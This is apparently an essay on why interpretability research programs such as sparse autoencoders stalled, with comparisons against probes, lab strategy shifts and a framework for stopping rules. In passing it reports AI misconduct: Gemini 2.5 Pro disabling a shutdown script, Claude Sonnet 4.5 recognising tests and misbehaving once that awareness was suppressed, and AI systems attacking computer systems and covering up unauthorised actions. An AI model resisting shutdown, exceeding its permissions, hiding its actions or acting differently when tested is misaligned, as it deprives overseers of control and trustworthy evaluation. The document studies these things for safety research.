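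The original autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text, without model-generated conversations, so the team finetuned them on chat data. This closed about half the gap, and training new autoencoders entirely on chat data did no better. The team also trained dense probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions. On familiar test prompts, these probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations. On unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the finetuned autoencoders, so the reconstructions had lost information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts.

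The baseline scored 0.999, so a sparse autoencoder could do little better than match it on this test. The team had said that coming close would also be encouraging. Afterwards, they were less sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have won, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. It could depend on the judgments of whoever labeled the data.

### More tasks and stronger baselines

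Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines. For each dataset, they picked whichever of five standard classifiers did best on validation data. They then repeated the choice with autoencoder probes among the options and checked whether accuracy on new test data improved. Autoencoder probes did best on the validation data for 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. The probes also brought no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when many training labels were wrong.

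Performance also dropped on unfamiliar data. One sparse autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature responded mainly to the English words.

Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how easily a weak baseline can produce a positive result. Probes that used dictionary items from only the last token of each prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the autoencoder probes could use every token, they beat the baselines on 19.6%. That figure dropped to 8.7% once the baselines also had a good way of using every token. An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for autoencoders on one dataset, but its baseline combined tokens in a way that Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly.

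*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model, which means changing it so that its answers include a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for autoencoder features, with 500 for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models. A language model scored each steered answer separately from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a zero on any of them made the final score zero.

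| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | |
| Autoencoder item chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder item chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The "difference between averages" method takes a model's average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts its average activations on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. This simple method beat autoencoders at both tasks.

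The last two rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a good detector with the wrong label. Counting words still does almost as well. Better selection did not improve steering. The linear probe, which was excellent at detection, steered even worse than the autoencoders. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels they used were often shallow and blame them for part of the poor performance.

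### Google DeepMind's decision

Smith and colleagues changed course because several groups had gotten negative results in parallel. They found their own results disheartening, but those alone would not have been enough. Besides the work on probing and steering, another study had found autoencoders no better than baselines for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. If autoencoders were a big step forward, the team argued, "it should not be so hard to find compelling scenarios where they beat baselines."

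They therefore gave lower priority to fundamental research on autoencoders, an early step in the team's wider change of aims that year. They also speculated that the field had put too much into the method. Training Gemma Scope, the public set of DeepMind autoencoders that most of these comparisons used, took more than a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3. A linear probe, by contrast, needs a few thousand labeled examples and very little compute.

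The decision applied "for the moment", and the team would keep autoencoders as a tool and return to research on them if someone made progress on their main faults. They said they could not tell which faults were fundamental and which were fixable. One fault, absorption, occurs when a general item stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over part of its function, and a small change to the training objective had already reduced it. The team wanted future work to focus on why autoencoders fail at practical tasks, and much less on the trade-off between error and sparsity.

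### Was the method bad or the task easy?

In the discussion of the post, Marks, who had worked on an audit of a model with a hidden goal, disagreed with the team's interpretation of its experiment. He argued that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiment tested an idea about classifiers, and its failure was evidence more about interpretability in general than about autoencoders.

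Marks said that when a simple baseline does well, people can conclude either that the method is worse than it seemed or that the task was easier than it seemed, which makes interpretability of any kind less necessary for it. He counts a linear probe as such a baseline when people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. Nanda, of the DeepMind team, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against autoencoders if linear probes can detect it and autoencoders can't. He would have been satisfied if autoencoders had come a close second, but the size of the gap suggested that they had not found the right concepts.

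Marks's distinction is useful, and the results fall on different sides of it. The near-perfect dense probe mainly shows that detecting harmful intent was easy. The autoencoders are at fault for the information missing from their reconstructions and for an item for "living room" that fails in French. The AxBench detection results fall in between, because much of the fault lay with the labels. Someone choosing a monitor today would pick the linear probe whichever conclusion is right. The distinction matters more to someone funding research, because an easy task calls for a harder test, while a faulty method needs repair or replacement.

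The best argument for sparse autoencoders is that, unlike linear probes, they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. In the hidden-goal audit, researchers trained a model to pursue a secret objective, and autoencoders were one way to look for it. But a simpler method, searching the training data by meaning, worked well there too. Marks takes this as evidence that the audit was easier than expected.

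Autoencoders have also exposed faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best autoencoder features for separating their harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have done well without learning anything about harm. They removed this and similar clues before training any of the final probes, so the linear probe that outperformed the autoencoders had also benefited from what the autoencoders revealed. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Three language models voting on a sample of 1,000 sentences judged 25% of the labels to be wrong.

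Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that a linear classifier could find the same mislabeled sentences. The comparison isn't quite fair, since by then they knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. Checking a dataset with autoencoders also takes little work, because Neuronpedia already displays labels for many of their features.

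Marks puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in discovering the unexpected. He sees more value in controlling what a model relies on when no dataset isolates that factor. In one experiment, a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues removed the dictionary items related to gender, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Other researchers later got good results by just deleting gendered words. Marks concedes that this makes him less confident the method will work on harder cases, but he thinks the argument for trying it there still holds.

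### Better labels and better steering

If poor labels explain part of the AxBench result, better labels should improve it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that choosing features by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token raised steering scores on all three models tested.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each dictionary item, they looked for a tag whose posts activated it on an unusually large share of tokens, and they kept the 50 best item-tag pairs from each site. On several sites, steering with these items did about as well as LoRA had done in AxBench. Those scores are far above the 0.165 that Wu and colleagues reported for autoencoders and also above the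 score for the difference between averages, but still below the score for prompting.

However, Jørgensen and Hansen changed the task as well as the labels. Wu and colleagues fixed a list of concepts and asked each method to steer towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for pairs of items and concepts that matched well, so they tested only concepts that the dictionary represented clearly. Their result is good evidence that some items control the concept in their label, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder will have a usable item for a concept somebody needs. The new labels also depend on human tags, although part of the method's original appeal was that it needed no labeled data. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it for research more than for products.

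### Use in late 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders widely and continue to publish new work on them, such as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026), which covers how to choose features for steering. They also use transcoders, a related design trained to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. Because Gemma Scope and similar sets of trained autoencoders are free to download, the high cost of training matters mainly to people who want to study a new model.

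Researchers' expectations of sparse autoencoders have fallen much further than their use of them. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga reports hearing from other researchers that the method doesn't work, and calls this an overcorrection. In a reply to Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers now groups autoencoders with clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that may or may not be meaningful. He still considers them useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model, but no longer expects them to reveal the directions the model uses. Marks largely agreed, and said he had always treated them that way.

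## How early warnings changed, or failed to change, research plans

Researchers became less hopeful about sparse autoencoders within about a year of the first serious criticism. Those in most of the older programs reacted more slowly, and those working on topology had mostly left before anyone published strong evidence against the approach. The dates below are approximate, and the exit year is the first year after each program's busiest period.

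| Program | Took off | First strong warning | Exit | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2013 | 2018: some maps hardly change when the weights are random | 2020 | 2 |
| Neuron labels | 2015 | 2018: deleting the clearest neurons does no extra damage | 2024 | 6 |
| Probing for grammar | 2016 | 2018: probes do nearly as well on an untrained network | 2022 | 4 |
| Finding beliefs without labels | 2022 | 2023: the probes find other features just as readily | 2024 | 1 |
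| Topology | 2018 | 2023: a topological summary of the weights is roughly their variance | 2022 | −1 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | 2024: the usual scores hide a large drop in performance | 2025, in part | 1 |

The gaps depend on which warning we count from. In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation produced the same map for a cat and a dog. The gap for saliency maps doubles if we count from that observation, and the gap for neuron labels halves if we count from the 2021 study of BERT.

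The time before a program's first warning matters as much as the time researchers take to respond to it. Saliency maps were popular for five years before their best-known test, which involved randomizing a network's weights and could have been done in 2014. Sparse autoencoders and the search for beliefs drew strong criticism within about a year, perhaps because researchers had learned from the earlier programs what to test.

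A short gap between a warning and researchers leaving a method also doesn't show that the warning caused them to leave. Researchers left saliency maps largely because language models raised different questions, and they stopped focusing on individual neurons because they believed that networks represent features in superposition. Evidence most clearly changed plans at Google DeepMind, where the team attributed its decision on sparse autoencoders to its own negative results and those of other groups.

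### Grad-CAM in medicine

Some methods stay in use much longer among the people who apply them than among the researchers who study them. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 21 of 32 studies (66%) used Grad-CAM or a close relative. Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of explanation methods counted in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies, of which 47 used an explanation method and 31 used Grad-CAM. Many medical studies don't explain their models at all. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of 213 studies explained theirs.

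Grad-CAM passed the random-weights test, and the 3D imaging review has no separate entry for guided backpropagation, which failed it, so these counts don't mean that medical researchers ignored the 2018 warning. Grad-CAM's poor performance compared with radiologists in 2022 is a more relevant warning.

But researchers still seem to judge heat maps by how they look. According to a review of 18 explanation tools for kidney stones, cited in *StoneXAI-Net*, researchers often present heat maps without measuring how faithful the maps are to the model.

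### Four signs and their false alarms

A funder who had just read about sparse autoencoders might have turned down the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026). The method starts with two copies of a language model and trains one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so nothing in it directly encourages descriptions that are true or even readable. Many of the published examples are case studies.

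The method was useful anyway. Its descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. AI agents using them beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 for test awareness.

Hand-picked examples and scores internal to the method are two of the four signs that recurred in the programs that disappointed people. Most of these signs also appear in work that proved useful:

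| Sign | Disappointing work that showed it | Useful work that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked examples | Saliency maps, neuron labels, early sparse autoencoders | Natural language autoencoders, the Jacobian lens |
| Scores internal to the method | Neuron labels, topology, sparse autoencoders | Natural language autoencoders |
| No simple baseline, or a weak one | Saliency maps, early grammar probing, neural persistence | No clear case |
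| Results that change with the dataset | Neuron labels, contrast-consistent search | Linear probes used as detectors |

A sign that is common in good work tells us little. Suppose one new program in five will last, and that 80% of the failures and 50% of the successes show some sign. (These numbers are invented.) Among programs with the sign, the share that will last is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 14\%$$

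That isn't much lower than the 20% we started with, and a funder who stopped every program with the sign would lose half of the successes. If only 10% of successes showed the sign, the success rate among programs with the sign would fall to 3%. A missing baseline may be a sign of this stronger kind, but we can't estimate real rates from the table because it covers too few programs and they were chosen partly because they stalled.

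A method can also fail without showing the early warning signs. The original paper on contrast-consistent search used many datasets and included simple baselines, but the method's dependence on the prompt became obvious only after other researchers designed prompts to expose it.

The early warnings about neurons may have been the most damaging false alarm. In 2023, neurons showed three of the four warning signs: few were easy to interpret, the standard score was unreliable, and labels changed with the dataset. Three years later, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search does, with no extra training or labeled examples. The neurons they used also helped an auditor find behaviors hidden in finetuned models, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it.

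If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years trying to untangle networks that they could have studied directly. But the fourth sign remains. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to the new neuron results by recalling that people wanted interpretability because models can do unexpected and harmful things in untested situations. A description that works on ordinary text might fail in those situations.

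### Why warnings took so long to have an effect

Guided backpropagation stayed in use for years after people had noticed its faults, partly because it produced clear pictures. Researchers must also have other reasons for staying with a faulty method, because those working on grammar probing took longer to leave, even though it mostly produced tables of accuracy.

The lack of a good measure of success probably did more harm. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that if we replace one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, a language model usually gets as bad as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Most papers reported the damage in a way that made it look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and that it rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction and to 12 if zeros replace the activations. A common score, the share of the loss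 recovered, is then

$$\frac{12 - 2.2}{12 - 2.0} = 0.98$$

To express the damage as lost compute, suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.7 and the excess above that is proportional to $C^{-0.15}$, where $C$ is the training compute. The reconstruction raised the excess from 0.3 to 0.5, so although it scored 98%, it left the model only as good as one trained with $(0.3/0.5)^{1/0.15} \approx 1/30$ of the compute.

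Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed with Bushnaq that the scores were a problem and replied that nobody knew how to evaluate the quality of a sparse autoencoder. He guessed that they could be useful anyway. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said the team had kept trying to improve "pretty mediocre metrics" because they were at least numbers. He didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. So the field had a benchmark that people could compete on, which may have been worse than having none, because a falling error looked like progress.

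The influence of sunk costs is hard to demonstrate, even if it is easy to suspect. Google DeepMind had used a great deal of compute on its public autoencoders and still lowered their priority in March 2025. The appeal of clever methods may matter more. Nanda and colleagues admit that they, like other interpretability researchers, are strongly biased towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques.

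They contrast this with their investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never needed to look at its activations.

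Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames deference to leading figures. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that the field's track record should determine how much attention it gets, and that the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers have had too much influence. Commenting on Google DeepMind's change of plan later that year, he criticized a "genius worship culture" and gave Olah as his example.

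His evidence is a list of disappointments, including saliency maps, neuron labels and sparse autoencoders. He adds a 2023 study of Chinchilla. Researchers needed months to find the components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The list supports his claim that hopes were too high, but it can't show that deference was the reason. Saliency maps and grammar probing had similar troubles without Anthropic's backing, and Olah's reputation and efforts didn't keep topology going. Well-known people can also lead others to abandon a line of research sooner. Google DeepMind's announcement probably persuaded some researchers who would have ignored the same results from a student.

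Hendrycks also thinks the goal itself is flawed. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, and he doubts that any explanation short enough for a person to understand could cover the rare cases where much of the danger lies. He recommends studying patterns spread across many neurons, which he has worked on himself. In May 2025 he called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", a claim that is hard to defend now that developers use interpretability to audit their models before release.

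### Potts's defense

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, thinks the greater danger is dismissing a field too early. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he points out that much of the AI field once treated neural networks as a joke. Language generation was a niche topic until it came to define AI, and reinforcement learning went from unfashionable to central in 2022. He therefore recommends judging interpretability claim by claim.

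He answers the objection that interpretability never improves anything with two examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better ImageNet classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, attention components that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another kind of language model. He answers the objection that networks are too complicated to understand by pointing out that people built them and can inspect every part, and that biologists haven't given up despite having neither advantage.

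Potts's examples of fields that recovered are hand-picked too. He doesn't count the dismissed fields that never recovered, so his list shows only that early dismissal is sometimes wrong. His advice to judge claims separately is still sound, and it would have helped with saliency maps, where a few methods failed a test that others passed. It helps less with deciding whether to renew a grant, which requires judging the program as a whole.

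Potts concedes the most on safety, where he had no interpretability success story to offer in August 2025. When GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people found the problem by watching its behavior and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody learned anything useful from its activations. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behavior for now and invest seriously in interpretability for the long term.

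A success followed within months. Anthropic found no misalignment when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers compared its activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Nanda and colleagues consider this a partial repair to a safety evaluation that had stopped working. They add that sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction, despite all the work that had gone into them.

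### Three organizations change course

Organizations rarely explain in public why they have given up on a main line of research. Three that did gave quite different reasons.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI alignment since the early 2000s, was the frankest about its program's failure. In 2017 it began looking for a new way to build AI that would not depend on today's machine learning and would be easier to align, partly because some of the AI's reasoning would be transparent. This was not interpretability research in the usual sense. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left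 to keep it as their main work.

Soares could not say whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He and others still had some hope for the theory, but they stopped partly because they expected powerful AI to arrive before such slow work could produce useful results. That can be a good reason to end a program even if its central idea is right. Most of the research was private, so outsiders had little chance to warn MIRI earlier or to work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

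MIRI didn't have a replacement ready for the project. Some staff left, some tried to rescue it, and others began new experiments. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the organization spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while still supporting the old research on a smaller scale. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

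Google DeepMind's team had more evidence when it announced in December 2025 that it had changed its aims over the past year. Nanda and colleagues considered both their negative results with sparse autoencoders and the field's successes, which they concluded had come from very incomplete understanding. They think a network has some clear structure that drives much of its behavior and a long tail of messy rules that nobody has made much progress on, so they decided to work with the clear structure.

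New opportunities also mattered, because models had begun to do things that researchers could previously only imagine, such as recognizing when they were being tested. The team accepts that "in a strictly technical sense" it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but it doesn't claim that the goal is impossible or that everyone should abandon it.

Lindsey, who described the shift at Anthropic on December 3, 2026, gives different kinds of reasons for it. The team's main aim used to be to explain a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model into interpretable components. He first cites the urgency of other work, not a failure of the earlier aim. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, and its written reasoning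 may not reveal this. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The difference affects what each announcement implies about the original goal. Google DeepMind's results are evidence against particular methods for reaching it. Anthropic's reasons are weak evidence about whether a full account is possible, since a team can put aside a promising long-term project during an emergency. MIRI's statement is evidence that one talented group made too little progress in about four years, but the cause remains unknown.

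### Does asking for results drive out basic science?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's new approach in a comment on its announcement. He argued that open-ended curiosity often drives important scientific work, and that people who must first explain how their research will have an impact will avoid such work. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. If they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years, they might have worked on something else. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety research no longer tries to solve the whole problem, though he later clarified that he was mainly criticizing other parts of the field.

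One reply was that most progress in the world comes from small steps, so anyone who thinks small steps can greatly reduce the risk should generally favor them. Nanda and colleagues had already accepted part of Ngo's argument. They agree that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and want some of the field to pursue it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. But they think interpretability already has a disproportionate amount of it, because the field attracts people who enjoy that kind of work. They also argue that recognizing a great idea is much harder than persevering with one.

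Asking a research program for predictions is different from asking it for a path to impact. Newton could not have said what mechanics would be good for, but his theory predicted the motions of the planets. Most of the stalled programs had trouble with predictions. In topology, for example, a count of holes didn't tell researchers how a network would treat a new input, and they could see this without asking what topology was for.

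Google DeepMind's version has both requirements. A successful prediction counts as evidence that an insight is true, but the phenomenon must also have some bearing on making advanced AI go well. Ngo's objection applies to this second requirement. A researcher with an accurate theory of some obscure behavior in a small model would meet the first requirement but could still struggle to justify the work.

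## How to write a stopping rule

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which work on an agenda ends or changes. Researchers in a struggling program can nearly always name one more improvement that might rescue it, and sometimes they are right. A stopping rule helps because people agree to it before they have results to defend.

### Why not wait a little longer?

Lakatos called a research program progressive as long as it keeps predicting new facts with some success, and degenerating when its supporters can only explain facts after the event. The work on line breaks was progressive because it led researchers to character sequences that disrupt the model's count. A program is degenerating if its supporters explain every failed deletion experiment by redundancy but never predict where the redundancy will be.

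Lakatos would not say how long a program could degenerate before researchers should abandon it, because some programs recover. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, seemed to lag behind its rival for decades. It pulled ahead in 1905 with a theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist*, replied that such a standard has practical force only with a time limit, since otherwise nobody knows when to apply it. But any limit is open to the objection "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?", because a program might be stopped just before it would have recovered.

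Lakatos answered that judging a program is different from telling people what to do. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating program, even after a rival has overtaken it, but must not deny its poor record. He also thought that research foundations should refuse to pay for such work, so they still have to decide when to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes an embarrassing case. In 1974 a follower, working closely with Lakatos, argued that the program that used environment to explain group differences in IQ scores was degenerating. Thirteen years later, research showed large differences in scores between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain these differences, and the environmental program took the lead.

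Feyerabend was right that nothing about a program determines when to give it up. But a funder can still decide when to stop by weighing the money and people's time that continuing would take against the chance that it will produce results. A program the funder stops may still turn out to be right.

### Six things to write down

Karl Popper held that honest people specify in advance what would make them give up their position, a maxim that Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, discusses. Here is how an imaginary team that labels neurons might follow it:

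1. Goal. Detect when a model deceives its users, including about things they can't check.
2. Proxy task and baseline. Pick out the deceptive answers in 2,000 conversations with models that another group has trained to lie about some subjects. The baselines are a linear probe and a second model that reads the answers.
3. Evidence and date. By June 30, 2027, the method must be at least five percentage points more accurate than the better baseline. The team gets one attempt and publishes the result.
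4. Outside judge. A researcher at another organization, who works on neither neurons nor probes, keeps the test conversations until that date and decides whether the method has passed.
5. Extensions. The team may have one extension of two months, and only if the judge agrees that a specific fault, such as corrupted data, spoiled the test.
6. Reopening. The team will look again if someone publishes a labeling tool with precision and recall above 0.8 on randomly chosen neurons.

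The judge decides only whether the team met the condition. If the judge also had to decide whether the program still seemed promising, the team could persuade the judge to let it continue whatever the result.

A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend asking whether success on the task would make you believe you were closer to the goal. By that standard, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error was a poor choice. A proxy task can be a prediction, such as that a certain intervention will have a certain effect. Researchers can also imitate the conditions they expect later. For example, to simulate a model whose answers are too advanced for people to judge, they could avoid reading a current model's answers and show them only to a weaker model.

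New programs need some time before they have to beat the baseline. Lakatos thought it wrong to drop a young program just because it had not yet overtaken a powerful rival, if it would count as progress were that rival not there. A funder could therefore ask for a surprising prediction that proves correct in the first stage and better results than the baseline in the second.

### When the proxy task drifts from the goal

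According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies strategically. They recommend that researchers regularly try to break their own proxy tasks.

Critics have replied that this is good practice but doesn't show when a proxy task has stopped measuring progress toward the goal. One partial solution is a second task that the judge keeps and the team never trains on. Suppose the team's detector improves from 70% to 90% on the main task. If it also improves from 68% to 84% on the second task, most of the gain is real. If it only improves from 68% to 69%, the team has learned the quirks of the main task and should replace that task. The replacement must keep the original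 deadline, or a team could keep changing tasks to avoid failing.

Another objection is that comparing methods with baselines penalizes understanding. An interpretability team has to study activations, and then the judge compares its method with a prompt that took an afternoon to write. A true explanation can lose that comparison, which is a good reason not to judge a program this way if its goal is to explain something. Testing its predictions is fairer. But if the goal is to build a monitor, the one that performs better and takes less effort to build should win.

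### How long is long enough?

Google DeepMind's team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if they see no sign that it is. In open-ended work, researchers may explore freely until the deadline, but should then show that what they found helps with some proxy task, even if they choose the task afterwards. If they can't, Nanda and colleagues advise at most one extension, of fixed length. They suggest making the decision with someone outside the project.

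The two-week limit is deliberately aggressive, and its proponents accept that some work, such as designing new kinds of models, needs longer. The limit applies to each approach to a problem, so a team can still take on a hard problem by trying a new approach when the two weeks are up.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which Nanda and colleagues admire, follows its curiosity until it understands a behavior and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. Nanda and colleagues think the team's unusually good judgment about what to study justifies this freedom, but they don't expect most readers to have judgment that good. A funder could reasonably give more freedom to a team with a record of findings that passed such checks.

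### What a failed test is worth

Suppose we think a program has a 20% chance of being sound. A sound program fails a certain test 20% of the time, and an unsound one fails it 70% of the time. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the program fails, the chance that it is sound becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.04}{0.60} \approx 6.7\%$$

It is easier to continue the calculation in odds. The program's odds start at 1 to 4. Each failure multiplies them by $0.2/0.7 = 2/7$, so they fall to 1 to 14 after one failure and 1 to 49 after two, which is a probability of 2%. A pass multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.3 = 8/3$.

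Let success be worth 100, and suppose that the next stage costs 5 and will succeed if the program is sound. The stage is then worth paying for when the chance of soundness is above 5%:

| Results so far | Chance that the program is sound | Expected gain from the next stage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 20% | 15 | Continue |
| One failure | 6.7% | 1.7 | Continue |
| Two failures | 2% | −3 | Stop |
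| One failure and one pass | 16% | 11 | Continue |

After two failures, the answer to Feyerabend's question is that waiting costs 5 and is worth 2.

People will disagree about the 20%. Someone who starts at 40% should stop after three failures, and someone who starts at 10% should stop after one. They can still negotiate a rule beforehand, which is much easier than agreeing on what a failure means after it has happened.

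The rule is also lenient. If every program takes two tests and stops only after failing both, the rule ends just 4% of sound programs but lets 51% of unsound ones continue. A funder who finds 51% too high should pay for more tests rather than stop programs after any failure, which would let only 9% of unsound programs continue but would end 36% of sound ones.

After one failure, a second test is worth up to 2. It has a two in three chance of failing, and a failure would save us from a stage with an expected loss of 3. If the test costs more than 2, we should skip it and pay for the next stage.

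All this assumes that the tests fail independently. Suppose instead that both depend on the same faulty tool, so that the second test sometimes just repeats the first result:

| How often the second test repeats the first | Chance of soundness after two failures | Expected gain from the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0% | −3.0 |
| Half the time | 4.8% | −0.2 |
| Nine times in ten | 6.3% | 1.3 |
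| Always | 6.7% | 1.7 |

In the last row, the second failure adds no evidence, so someone who stopped after two failures would be relying on evidence from only one. The money should fund a different kind of test. For neuron labels, that might mean intervening on the network instead of simulating activations again. Most of the comparisons that went against sparse autoencoders used the same public set of autoencoders, Gemma Scope, so they are not fully independent either.

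In his 2018 essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt writes that one failed attempt at an idea rules out only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out, so he asks why each attempt failed. He once spent months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, although he had the data to notice this within a couple of weeks. If attempts fail because of the idea itself, we should stop sooner than the table suggests, but if the tool is at fault, we should fix it.

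### When to reopen the work

If the Earth goes around the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, because it was too small for earlier instruments to measure. Those earlier searches would have found nothing even if the theory was true, so their failure was no evidence against it. Astronomers were right to keep the theory, but anyone who had shelved it should have written down how precise a telescope would need to be to make another search worthwhile.

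A good reopening condition names the weakness that might have caused the failure, such as a tool, a type of model, or an error in the test. New enthusiasm or the passage of time should not count. Both the tools and the models had changed by the time researchers argued for neurons again. With a note from 2023 listing those two conditions, funders would have known when to check.

How much a new result should change our minds depends on whether the old results still count. The program that failed twice has a 2% chance of being sound. If it now passes a test and the old failures still count, that chance rises only to 5.2%, barely enough to justify another stage. If we learn that a broken tool caused both failures, we should discard them and return to 20%, and the pass then raises the chance to 40%. The team should therefore keep its data, code and original tests, so that it can start reopening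 the work by rerunning the old test with the new tool.

### Staged funding and the order of tests

Under staged funding, a funder pays for one stage at a time and holds a go/no-go review after each to decide whether to fund the next. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, manages its grants more actively than most public funders. According to the National Academies, the law requires ARPA-E's program directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

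*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal data to study this system. Staff could abandon, shrink or extend projects, and they often made changes, especially to timelines. They reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. This suggests staff were cutting the weaker projects, although disruption from the cuts may explain some of the difference.

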